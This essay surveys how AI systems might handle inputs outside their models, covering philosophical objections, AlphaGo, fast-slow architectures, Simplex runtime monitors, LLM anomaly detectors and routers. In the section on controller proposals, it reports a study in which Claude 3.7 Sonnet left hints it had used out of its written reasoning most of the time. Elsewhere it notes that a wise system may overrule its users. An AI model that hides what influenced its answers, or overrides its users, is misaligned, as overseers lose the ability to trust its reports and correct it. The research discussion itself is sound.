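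Suppose an asset's true return is 0.8 percent a month, the average asset returns 0.6 percent, and the asset's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Treating the asset as average gives a bias of 0.2 and a squared error of 0.04. An estimate from five years of the asset's own data has no bias, but its variance is 25/60, or about 0.42, which is about ten times as large. The estimate becomes more accurate only after 625 months, or 52 years, and by then the company behind the asset may well have changed its business.

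The argument has limits, some of them important for out-of-model inputs. It applies when data is scarce, and with enough data the flexible method does better. Methods between the two extremes can also do better than either. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found in 2011 that portfolios combining equal weights with optimised ones usually beat equal weights alone. Machine learning engineers routinely reduce variance in similar ways. Very large neural networks also often predict well, even though they have far more adjustable numbers than a classical statistician would have advised.

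Low variance also does not protect against a change in the world. The nine-month rule would have misjudged many loyal customers of an airline that stopped flying during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fewer changes can break a rule with few inputs, which is a reason to expect simple rules to hold up better, but the formula does not prove that they will. Whether a simple rule holds up depends on whether the one fact it relies on is still true.

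Engineers can choose a fallback that relies on few assumptions about what the system has encountered. Isolating a patient in a side room works against many unknown infections because it assumes little more than that infections spread between people who share a room. Slowing down works for many unknown objects because a slower car needs less distance to stop, whatever is in the way. Such fallbacks can still be wrong. For example, a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going.

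## Can intuition or judgement be made into a component?

An experienced driver would not stop on a level crossing, even if nobody had taught her a rule against it. People tend to call this ability intuition when the answer comes at once and without reasons, and judgement when it involves weighing what matters. Knight thought manufacturers rely on it wherever they cannot calculate. A component with this ability might choose well where a simple fallback would do harm, but several philosophers and scientists have argued that building one is impossible.

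### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began making the oldest of these arguments in the 1960s. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart used it against programs that applied written rules to written facts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough for common sense. The brothers suggest that common sense may instead be a skill with no theory behind it. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years learns what typical cases look like and how to respond to them. Anyone who tries to write this knowledge down as rules either needs more common sense to apply them or ends up with formulas too complicated for a child to be using.

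If Dreyfus and Dreyfus are right, nobody can build a judgement module out of written rules. Johnson and colleagues partly agree, expecting any attempt to list all wise rules of thumb to fail, as the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades did. But a component can be explicit without containing explicit rules. Engineers have to specify its inputs, outputs and tests, but a neural network can learn how to get from the inputs to the outputs. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that neural networks escape their main objection, because a network can learn from examples without anyone having a theory of the subject.

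Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A network should treat a new input like earlier examples of the same type, but the examples don't settle what counts as the same type. The network trained on keyboards and porcupines had this problem, since its class for "anything else" covered little more than things like cups and skyscrapers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought a network might not generalise as people do unless it had human needs, emotions and a humanlike body. That now looks too strong, since large language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text without bodies, though they still generalise in ways that surprise their designers.

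Monica Anderson, an AI researcher, wanted to build what she called artificial intuition. Carlos Perez summarised her proposal in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* in 2017. She favours "model-free" mechanisms such as trial and error, table lookup, copying, and remembering past successes and failures. She argues that the parts should be unintelligent, because building an intelligent system from intelligent parts only moves the problem down a level. She accepts that the system's answers may not be optimal, repeatable or easy to explain.

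Anderson's methods are model-free in the sense that they need no theory of the subject. They still have a model in the broader sense used here, because a table of remembered cases covers only cases that resemble those in it. Giving up repeatability is also a serious drawback for a safety component, which engineers need to test before they rely on it. Anderson kept the details private to protect her intellectual property, so outsiders can't judge how well her own version works. She accepts deep learning as another route to artificial intuition, and that route has a well-documented example.

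### A trained intuition inside a search

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search all the possibilities. Strong players often say a good move simply looks right. AlphaGo had two trained networks that played a similar role to this intuition.

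The policy network took a position and gave each legal move a probability. It first trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and learned to predict the player's move 57 percent of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network took a position and estimated who would win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself, and from the results of those games.

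A search procedure used both networks. At each position it followed the move with the highest value of, roughly,

Q + c × P / (1 + N),

where Q is the average result the search has found after that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, one move has a P of 0.4 and another has a P of 0.01. If the first move's results are neither good nor bad, the search tries it about 40 times before it tries the second move once. If they are bad, it turns to the second move sooner. When the search reached a new position, it rated the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and used the rating to update Q for the moves that had led there. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had tried most often.

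The networks were true components, because DeepMind's engineers could measure the accuracy of each one separately or run one without the search. The policy network on its own won 85 percent of games against Pachi, one of the strongest open-source Go programs of the time.

This worked because feedback in Go is plentiful and easy to get. The rules never change, every game ends with a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A hospital cannot generate millions of cases of unlisted diseases to learn from, and it may learn the correct diagnosis months later or never.

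Even in Go, the trained intuition was weak in unusual positions. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which the policy network had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo misjudged its position for the next several moves and lost. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program of the same general type that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games, mostly by steering play towards large circular groups of stones, which seldom occur in normal games. KataGo could represent all these positions, which were legal, but it had trained on few like them.

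### Uses nobody has listed

A Go program starts with a complete list of legal moves. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no such list exists for ordinary life, because nobody can state in advance all the uses of even one object. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, as a paperweight or as something to crack coconuts on. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since you can know that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper without knowing that it has hard, sharp corners. On their view, a program works only with properties and relations that its designers supplied, openly or implicitly. It can recombine these but cannot discover new ones. They conclude that no algorithm could do what a person does when plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

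This would rule out a component that improvises, but not one that detects a strange case and then abstains, defers or uses a fallback.

The argument's weak step is going from "nobody can list the uses" to "no program can find them". Nobody can list all the prime numbers, but a program can test whether any given number is prime. Similarly, a program that represents an object's weight, shape and hardness could work out whether it would crack a coconut when someone needs one cracked. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could find this use if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners and that such corners break breakable things. A language model has absorbed a vast number of such facts, and nobody selected them with coconuts in mind. Roli and colleagues reply that the training data and the goal set by the designers still limit what a learning system can find. That is true, but the limit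 may be very loose, just as the 26 letters of the alphabet limit English sentences but still let people write new ones.

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as one of their examples. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, compared the work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. They claim that each of these insights is "not algorithmic".

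In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it. AI had already helped solve hundreds of other open problems since September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) mentions 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of the work, in which he steered it towards a promising analogy with a simpler problem and Claude then came up with dozens of steps that left him "in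 awe".

So a program can find at least some of the light switches. Defenders of the argument could reply that a person chose the problem and the analogy, and that nobody yet knows whether the proof contains new concepts. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. But Roli and colleagues made their claim about every step from one room to the next, so this reply defends a weaker claim than theirs.

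The result is weaker evidence about hospitals and roads, because Lean immediately accepts or rejects each proposed step, which is even better feedback than Go provides. Zvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects such methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming.

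The argument also concerns the choice of problems. Jaeger (2023) describes algorithms as operating in a small world where every problem is well defined, while a living thing has to work out which problems matter to it. According to the podcast notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still considered this a fundamental difference in July 2026. Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's actions do not come from a history of its own. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model does have such a history, in its trained weights and the text it has already processed.

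A triage component would not need goals of its own, because the hospital already aims to keep patients alive and stop infections from spreading. But it would have to work out what is relevant to those goals in a strange case, such as whether a patient's job or her recent holiday matters more. The mathematical results don't show how well a program would do that.

### A world that does not repeat itself

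Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that, for mathematical reasons, no program could master human dialogue in full generality, and that machine learning could not be extended to cope with it. Language models now converse on almost any subject, so the prediction now looks wrong, although one could still argue that they have not mastered dialogue "in full generality".

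Landgrebe and Smith make a broader argument in their newer work, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They hold that people, societies and most of nature are complex systems, whose behaviour never settles into a fixed statistical pattern. Their argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long enough stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. In a non-ergodic process the two can differ, which they illustrate with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round, so players who start with £100 have on average about £13,150 after 100 rounds. But a typical player has one loss for every win, and each pair multiplies her wealth by 0.9, so after 100 rounds she has about 52 pence.

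A trained network's test results indicate its future performance only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human affairs future inputs never do, so no amount of training can produce general intelligence. They add, correctly, that one cannot answer this argument by citing the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, or that there is a stable function to find.

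Their own example suggests a reply. A player can choose well in the gamble even though nobody can predict her path through it. If she stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round, a win multiplies her total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, and she typically has about £186 after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are far less regular than this gamble, which has fixed odds. Still, it can take much less to act sensibly than to predict what will happen, which is why the side room works as a fallback.

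They also say that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation". If so, responding adequately doesn't require an adequate mathematical model of the situation, because the brain has none. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a program would then need a model of the brain, which nobody could obtain because it would have to cover about 10²⁶ interacting particles. But DeepMind's engineers trained networks until the moves were good enough to beat Lee Sedol, without modelling his brain.

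In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that fresh tests would show machines failing on sequences absent from their training material. They had some reason to distrust the existing tests. OpenAI had examined 138 programming problems from a well-known benchmark that a strong model kept failing. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, and found that leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions from memory. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks after their paper, and it could not have leaked into the training data because nobody had found it before.

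Mathematics does not test Landgrebe and Smith's claim about a changing world, because the rules of logic stay the same. The claim does support the more modest conclusion that a component's record on past surprises can't guarantee its performance on future ones. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems are possible and useful, and a component for out-of-model inputs needs only a partial model.

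### Does a component have to care?

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (not the Smith of the previous argument) distinguished two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at. Judgement is deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but thought nothing in AI as currently conceived came close to judgement.

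Part of Smith's reasoning, as Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, is that seeing the world as made of objects is an achievement of intelligence, which AI researchers had taken as given. In his view, to take something as an object, a system must be able to get it right or wrong, and the difference must matter to the system. The triage program is given its list of 40 diseases, and it doesn't matter to the program if a patient has a 41st. Mitchell, a computer scientist and one of Johnson's co-authors, thinks much the same is true of language models, which receive the world already described in human text. She recalls a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

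If Cantwell Smith was right, no present method can produce a judgement module in his sense. But his argument doesn't imply that a module built with these methods would give wrong answers. A program could refer exactly the right patients to a doctor and still only be reckoning. The mathematical proofs are no evidence against him either, since Mitchell counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions as reckoning. This makes the argument hard to test. It is also easy to set aside for some purposes, because a device can be useful without caring about what it does, as a smoke alarm is.

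Caring may still make a practical difference. A nurse who cares about a patient may check on him again after completing the form, because she knows the form could be wrong about him. A program that has learned to complete forms correctly has no such motive. Engineers can reward a program for making further checks, but only experiments can show whether it will keep making them in cases the engineers did not foresee. Nurses and doctors also fall short of Cantwell Smith's ideal, especially at the end of a long shift. For the patient with the 41st disease, whether the program or the tired doctor makes fewer serious mistakes matters more than whether either meets that ideal.

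When two patients need the same bed, their families might reasonably want a person who can answer for the decision, even if a program would choose as well as the best doctors. Cantwell Smith feared above all that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgement. A component could help prevent that, without having judgement itself, by recognising such situations and deferring to a person.

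### Choosing between fast and slow thinking

The SOFAI architecture, short for "slow and fast AI", includes a metacognitive module, which monitors the system's own thinking and decides how much thought a problem needs. It chooses between fast solvers, which rely only on past experience, and slow solvers, which reason and search. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) takes the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning.

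In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), a fast solver answers first, in a time that does not grow with the size of the problem, and reports its confidence. The module then either accepts the answer or calls a slow solver. Suppose a delivery robot's fast solver proposes a route with an 80 percent chance of success, and a slow planner would raise this to 95 percent but take a minute. If a successful delivery earns 10 points and each minute of planning subtracts 1, the slow planner's expected score is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, against 8 for the fast answer, so the module should call the slow planner. If each minute subtracts 2 points, the slow planner's expected score drops to 7.5, and the module should accept the fast answer.

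In *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues applied the architecture to planning, where a program has to find a series of actions that reaches a goal. Their system solved a wider set of problems than leading planners, with what they considered an acceptable trade-off between time and accuracy. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) used a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Earlier versions picked one solver for each problem, but in this one the module also gives the fast model feedback and lets it try again before calling the slow one. The test problems were debugging programs and colouring networks so that no two linked points share a colour, and a computer can check the answers to both.

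These experiments show that a controller can save time and solve more problems, but they don't test it on inputs outside the model. The controller depends on the fast solver's confidence, and the triage program was 96 percent confident in disease 7. A slow solver with the same list of 40 diseases would reach the same answer more slowly. The arrangement can help with out-of-model inputs only if the slow solver has or can get information that isn't available to the fast one, as Waymo's engineers intend with the fast and slow parts of their driving software.

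Johnson and colleagues would give a controller more to do: checking that the system has the information it needs, choosing between conflicting strategies, and watching for absurd results. Their cardiologist, for instance, has to choose between her own judgement and her junior colleague's. They list five ways to build this in, and the table applies each to the triage program.

| Proposal | What it could do in the triage program | Has anyone built it? |
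|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Pause when confidence is low, then try again or seek outside confirmation | Yes. Some language systems look up documents when they are unsure of the next sentence. |
| Source tagging | Record how reliable each source of data is, and trust it less after errors | In part. Engineers have scored websites this way, but language models rarely keep such scores. |
| Controller layer | Let a separate part choose the method or audit the answer | Yes. SOFAI is one example, and networks trained to check mathematical solutions are another. |
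| Narration | Explain how the program chose its method | In part. Reasoning models write out their steps, though these can leave out what influenced the answer. |
| Cross-checking | Require several programs to agree, or to argue before a judge | Yes, in experiments. |

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time. Cross-checking did better in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in a baseline without debate. But the debaters could read the story. Three triage programs with the same 40 diseases would have no information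 about the 41st to share, and their agreement would only make the wrong diagnosis look more certain.

Making AI systems wise may also be undesirable, even if engineers learn how to do it. A system that acts on its own judgement is harder to predict than one that follows instructions, and it may overrule its users when they are right. Johnson and colleagues ask whether people could use a wise system maliciously, and whether people who rely on it might lose the habit of using their own judgement. They reply that wise people tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, and that humble, adaptable machines would be better than ever more capable ones without these qualities. The first reply is weak because traits that occur together in people may not do so in machines, a possibility they raise themselves. The second is more convincing for a component that can only abstain,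 defer or trigger a fallback. Such a component could miss problems or raise false alarms, and these mistakes can be serious, but it could not pursue a plan of its own.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident experts, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions saved lives. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that they largely agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. Intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with feedback. Chess players and firefighters can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make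 long-range political forecasts generally cannot, and their confidence does not indicate whether they are right.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who felt his patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He was often right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

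AlphaGo met both conditions, and so does a program that gets its proofs checked in Lean. An input outside the model seems to fail both, since the system has no memory of the right answer. An intuition module would probably still produce an answer, possibly with great confidence, but there would be no reason to trust its diagnosis of a disease that isn't on the system's list.

Intuition might be more trustworthy about whether something is wrong than about what is wrong. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as he expected, the living room was too hot, and everything was strangely quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He couldn't have recognised the true situation, but he knew ordinary kitchen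 fires well enough to feel that this wasn't one, and he didn't need to know what was wrong to order his men out.

Engineers can train that kind of intuition, because ordinary inputs are plentiful and the feedback on them is good, but it has the same limits as any other detector. The story may also make intuition look better than it is, since people remember the officer who left just in time and forget those who pulled their crews out of ordinary kitchen fires.

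Practice might also help with the choice of action, if surprises have enough in common. Leaving the building is a good response to many kinds of unexplained danger in a fire, and an officer could learn this from a series of fires that were each strange in a different way. A component could get similar practice if someone gave it a wide enough range of surprises and could tell it how well it responded.

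## Where would the component sit, and what would train it?

How much a component could learn from such practice depends on where engineers put it, because that determines what information it gets and which decisions it can change. The table compares four placements.

| Placement | What it has access to | What it can override | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter before the main system | The input only | Everything, since it can keep the input away from the main system | It has to guess which inputs the main system will get wrong |
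| An extra output on the main network | The network's internal features | Nothing, unless other software acts on the alarm | It misses whatever the features leave out |
| A separate monitor with a backup controller | Its own sensors and the main system's planned action | The action, just before it takes effect | It steps in too often, or misses dangers outside its own simple model |
| A slow general model that a cheap detector calls | A picture or description of the scene, and broad general knowledge | The choice among a few prepared responses | Its answer comes too late, or the detector never calls it |

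### Before the main system or inside it

In the hospital, a filter would send patients with strange symptoms straight to a doctor, so the triage program could not misdiagnose them. But the filter would have to predict the program's mistakes without access to anything the program computes.

Many AI services already use routers, which send easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one. One router tested in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) had an under-escalation rate (choosing too weak a method) of 18 percent and an over-escalation rate (choosing a more expensive method than the problem needed) of 33 percent. Routers that cut the under-escalation rate to between 6 and 11 percent raised the over-escalation rate to between 63 and 71 percent.

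Routers are usually trained to get the most accuracy for the money, which makes them worst at the hardest questions. Such a router escalates a question when the expensive model is much more likely than the cheap one to answer it correctly. Suppose the cheap and expensive models' chances are 40 and 80 percent on a fairly hard question, and 2 and 5 percent on a very hard one. Escalating gains 40 percentage points on the first question but only 3 on the second, so the very hard question stays with the cheap model. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports this pattern in current routers and calls it difficulty blindness. The pattern makes sense for saving money, but a hospital filter that worked the same way would hold back the strangest cases, which most need a doctor.

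An extra output on the main network has more information to use and adds almost no computation. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a small probe that takes about 0.026 milliseconds to predict, from the internal activations of a robot's control network, whether the robot's attempt will fail. But a probe can use only the information the network has kept, so it would not have helped with the network whose features for dogs and cats were almost the same.

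### A separate monitor with a backup

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple mechanism monitors a complex controller and takes over before the controller does something unsafe. The complex controller here was a person, but it could also be a neural network.

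The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. A car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. So the monitor tests whether the current state is recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on.

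For a car at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, the safety margin is

h = d − v² / (2a),

because v²/(2a) is the distance the car needs to stop. The backup takes over when

h < ε.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 40 metres away, the margin is 15 metres and the main controller stays in charge. The threshold ε has to be at least as large as the most the margin could shrink before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can speed up by 4 metres per second every second, the margin can shrink by about 3 metres between checks, so an ε of 5 metres is enough.

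This test doesn't depend on whether the situation is new. The driving software might mistake the wall for fog, or for something nobody has thought of, and the car would still brake. Simplex can therefore handle some out-of-model inputs without detecting them. But the monitor also relies on a model, which holds only if the distance sensor detects the wall and the brakes work as assumed. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. Stopping would then take 200 metres, and the monitor would switch far too late.

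*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Perception Simplex, which applies the idea to driverless cars. The monitor in Perception Simplex uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A sofa on the motorway counts as an obstacle even if the software has no category for furniture, but a flooded road might not count. The monitor can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, which makes the car overcautious. In Bansal and colleagues' own design, the monitor first sends the driving software the safety limit that its plan would break, and stops the car only if the next plan would also break a limit.

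Engineers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if this happens as soon as the test is passed, which can make control flip back and forth. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval.

The need to avoid false alarms shaped the F-16 system more than anything else. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground until they felt they had to pull up. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. By that standard, pilots would soon turn off the detectors for which less than 3 percent of alarms would be real.

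*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use. For a car or an aircraft, they can start from the laws of motion, but a hospital has no such formula for how close a patient with an unknown infection is to becoming impossible to save.

### A fast alarm and a slow adviser

A large general model might recognise that a roof is on fire and that a drone should not land on it, but it may take many seconds to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore call such a model only when a detector that needs little computation raises an alarm. Software on the drone describes the camera's view in words, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers. The detector compares these numbers with those from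 earlier, ordinary flights and raises an alarm if even the closest matches are too different. Its threshold is set to allow the usual 5 percent false alarm rate. After an alarm, the large model decides whether the drone should carry on or use a prepared response, such as landing in a field.

While the drone waits for the answer, its planner makes only movements that keep the prepared responses possible, which usually means slowing down. In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the refuge the large model had chosen. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent, and one that started planning a recovery only after the danger was clear succeeded in 15 percent.

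The small model took 0.028 seconds. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, took 18.9 seconds and judged 90 percent of odd situations correctly. But the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for the answer, so the perfect recovery rate and the 90 percent accuracy come from different systems. On a real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which took about 3 seconds and had judged 77 percent of the odd situations correctly.

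Later work does the slow reasoning before the alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ask general models during ordinary operation what could go wrong at a site and where a drone could land. Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, checking a place against the stored dangers takes 0.011 seconds, and planning a route takes 1.28 seconds. The dangers are broad, such as "near human", and a scene counts as unsafe if its description is unusually close to one of them. On a walking robot in a room under construction, this method treated a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as unsafe.

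The best version in each of three settings scored 90 to 97 percent, taking the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and on unsafe scenes, compared with 83 to 87 percent for the best reasoning model that had to answer immediately. But no version was best in all three settings, and the one that scored 97 percent on descriptions of boating scenes scored 73 percent on the walking robot. A surprise unlike any of the stored dangers would also go undetected.

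A slow adviser has more time to answer on a boat than in a car. In 16 seconds a boat moving at one knot covers about 8 metres, while a car at 30 metres per second covers nearly 500. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, had vision-language models choose between holding position and following one of several short paths that other software had already checked. In 40 harbour scenes, GPT-5 chose a manoeuvre that people considered acceptable 68 percent of the time and took 16.1 seconds. A faster setting scored 60 percent in 6.7 seconds. Always keeping to starboard was acceptable in 50 percent of scenes and holding position in 45 percent, with no delay. Forty scenes are too few to be sure of these differences. In a live trial the answer took about 30 seconds, though a human operator can also need more than 20 seconds to take over a vessel. The researchers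 had to raise the alarm by hand in that trial.

Lightweight monitors remain useful alongside large ones. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a check on whether a robot's planned movements were consistent caught 99 percent of erratic failures in one task. The paper used a vision-language model to detect robots that moved smoothly but made no progress, and some of the models tested mistook a box's closed lids for open ones. According to *ReAP* (2026), many vision-based monitors rely on models with billions of parameters and need far more computation than a light check at every step.

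### Training on what nobody has seen

Developers need examples of surprises to train a component that has to choose a response, and to count how many it misses. By definition, nobody has examples of the surprises that matter most, so developers use substitutes.

One substitute is to hide some of the known classes. The hospital could remove 8 diseases from the list, retrain the program on the other 32, and treat patients with the missing 8 as if their diseases were unknown. Five rounds would hide each of the 40 diseases once. This method uses real patients with confirmed diagnoses, but the hospital has already come across all 40 diseases, so they are probably more common and easier to recognise than the 41st. The results also depend on which diseases are hidden together, because a hidden strain of influenza is harder to notice if another strain stays on the list.

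Engineers can also create unusual cases for training. *Fail-RAG* (2026) notes that training a model to recognise robots' failures requires recorded failures. *Guardian* (2025) creates failures by altering records of successful runs, which produced about 36,000 examples. A model trained on them achieved the best results yet on three sets of real-world tests that it had not trained on, so invented failures can help a model recognise real ones. However, these failures are all variations on successes, which real surprises may not be. Christensen and colleagues used AI to add fires and signs to some of their harbour photographs, and they warn that such scenes may be easier than real ones because the additions stand out more.

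Christensen and colleagues suggest using operators' takeovers as training data. Records of human interventions contain real surprises and people's responses to them, but they include only the problems that someone noticed, and people also intervene when nothing is wrong. The bias towards noticed problems can grow once the component is in use. If doctors examine only the patients it flags, the records will omit those it missed, and a new version trained on these records will learn to miss the same patients.

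The last substitute is a reward for declining to answer. Under the hospital's costs for errors and referrals, a program that cannot distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones does best to refer no one if it is right 97 percent of the time, and everyone if it is right 94 percent of the time. The mix of easy and hard cases in training can therefore determine how often the program declines, even if the hospital's mix is different. The reward also applies only to cases in the training data, so the program learns to decline on cases like the hard ones it was trained on, and may not learn to decline on the kinds of cases that were missing.

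An engineer can limit how much the system depends on these substitutes. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a detector for a four-legged robot that reads gauges. One part classifies known kinds of failure. The other measures how far the robot's observations differ from its model's predictions, so only the first part needs examples of failures.

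### Keeping the component independent and in use

Suppose a car's main software misses 1 obstacle in 100 and so does its monitor. If their errors are independent, they will both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. But if both use the same image-processing step, and that step loses 1 obstacle in 1,000, they will both miss at least 1 in 1,000. Bansal and colleagues argue that extra copies of a learned component don't solve this, because the copies share faults. They say the monitor should use a different method or sensor. Safety standards are stricter and forbid the monitor from using a neural network's unverified output. Bansal and colleagues would allow this if the output doesn't depend on the part under test. For example, the monitor could use the network's lane markings to check its obstacle detection. Their definition still lets the monitor and the main software share a sensor, so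 a faulty sensor could mislead both.

Training the component together with the main network creates a different problem. A gate would decide how much weight each one gets. Nearly all the training inputs are ordinary and the main network handles them well, so the gate can do well by ignoring the component. In the hospital, a component that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.5 percent of patients. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar failure in three trained routers, which almost always chose the most common option and scored about 79.3 percent, the same as always choosing it. Removing the information they were supposed to use made no difference. On a test of medical questions, a router's choices led to correct answers 39 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for the best choice on each question.

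A neglected component also stops improving. In a mixture-of-experts network, a gate sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes "dying experts", which get no training signal because the gate gave them too little weight at the start. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, calculate how long recovery takes. If the gate gives an expert a small probability *x*, the expert affects the result only in proportion to *x*, so the training signal to its gate score is proportional to *x*. A change in the score then changes the probability in proportion to *x* again. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one,

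rate of growth of x ≈ c × x²,

where *c* is a constant, and the recovery time is roughly proportional to 1/*x*. An expert at 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 100 times as long to recover as one at 1 in 100, even though it is the better expert all along. Recovery can be much faster under other conditions.

The usual remedy is a penalty that makes the gate use all the experts about equally, which would be wrong for a component that should take over for 1 patient in 200. The opposite collapse also happens. In *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026), routers increasingly chose the most expensive model as their budgets grew, even when a cheaper one would have done as well.

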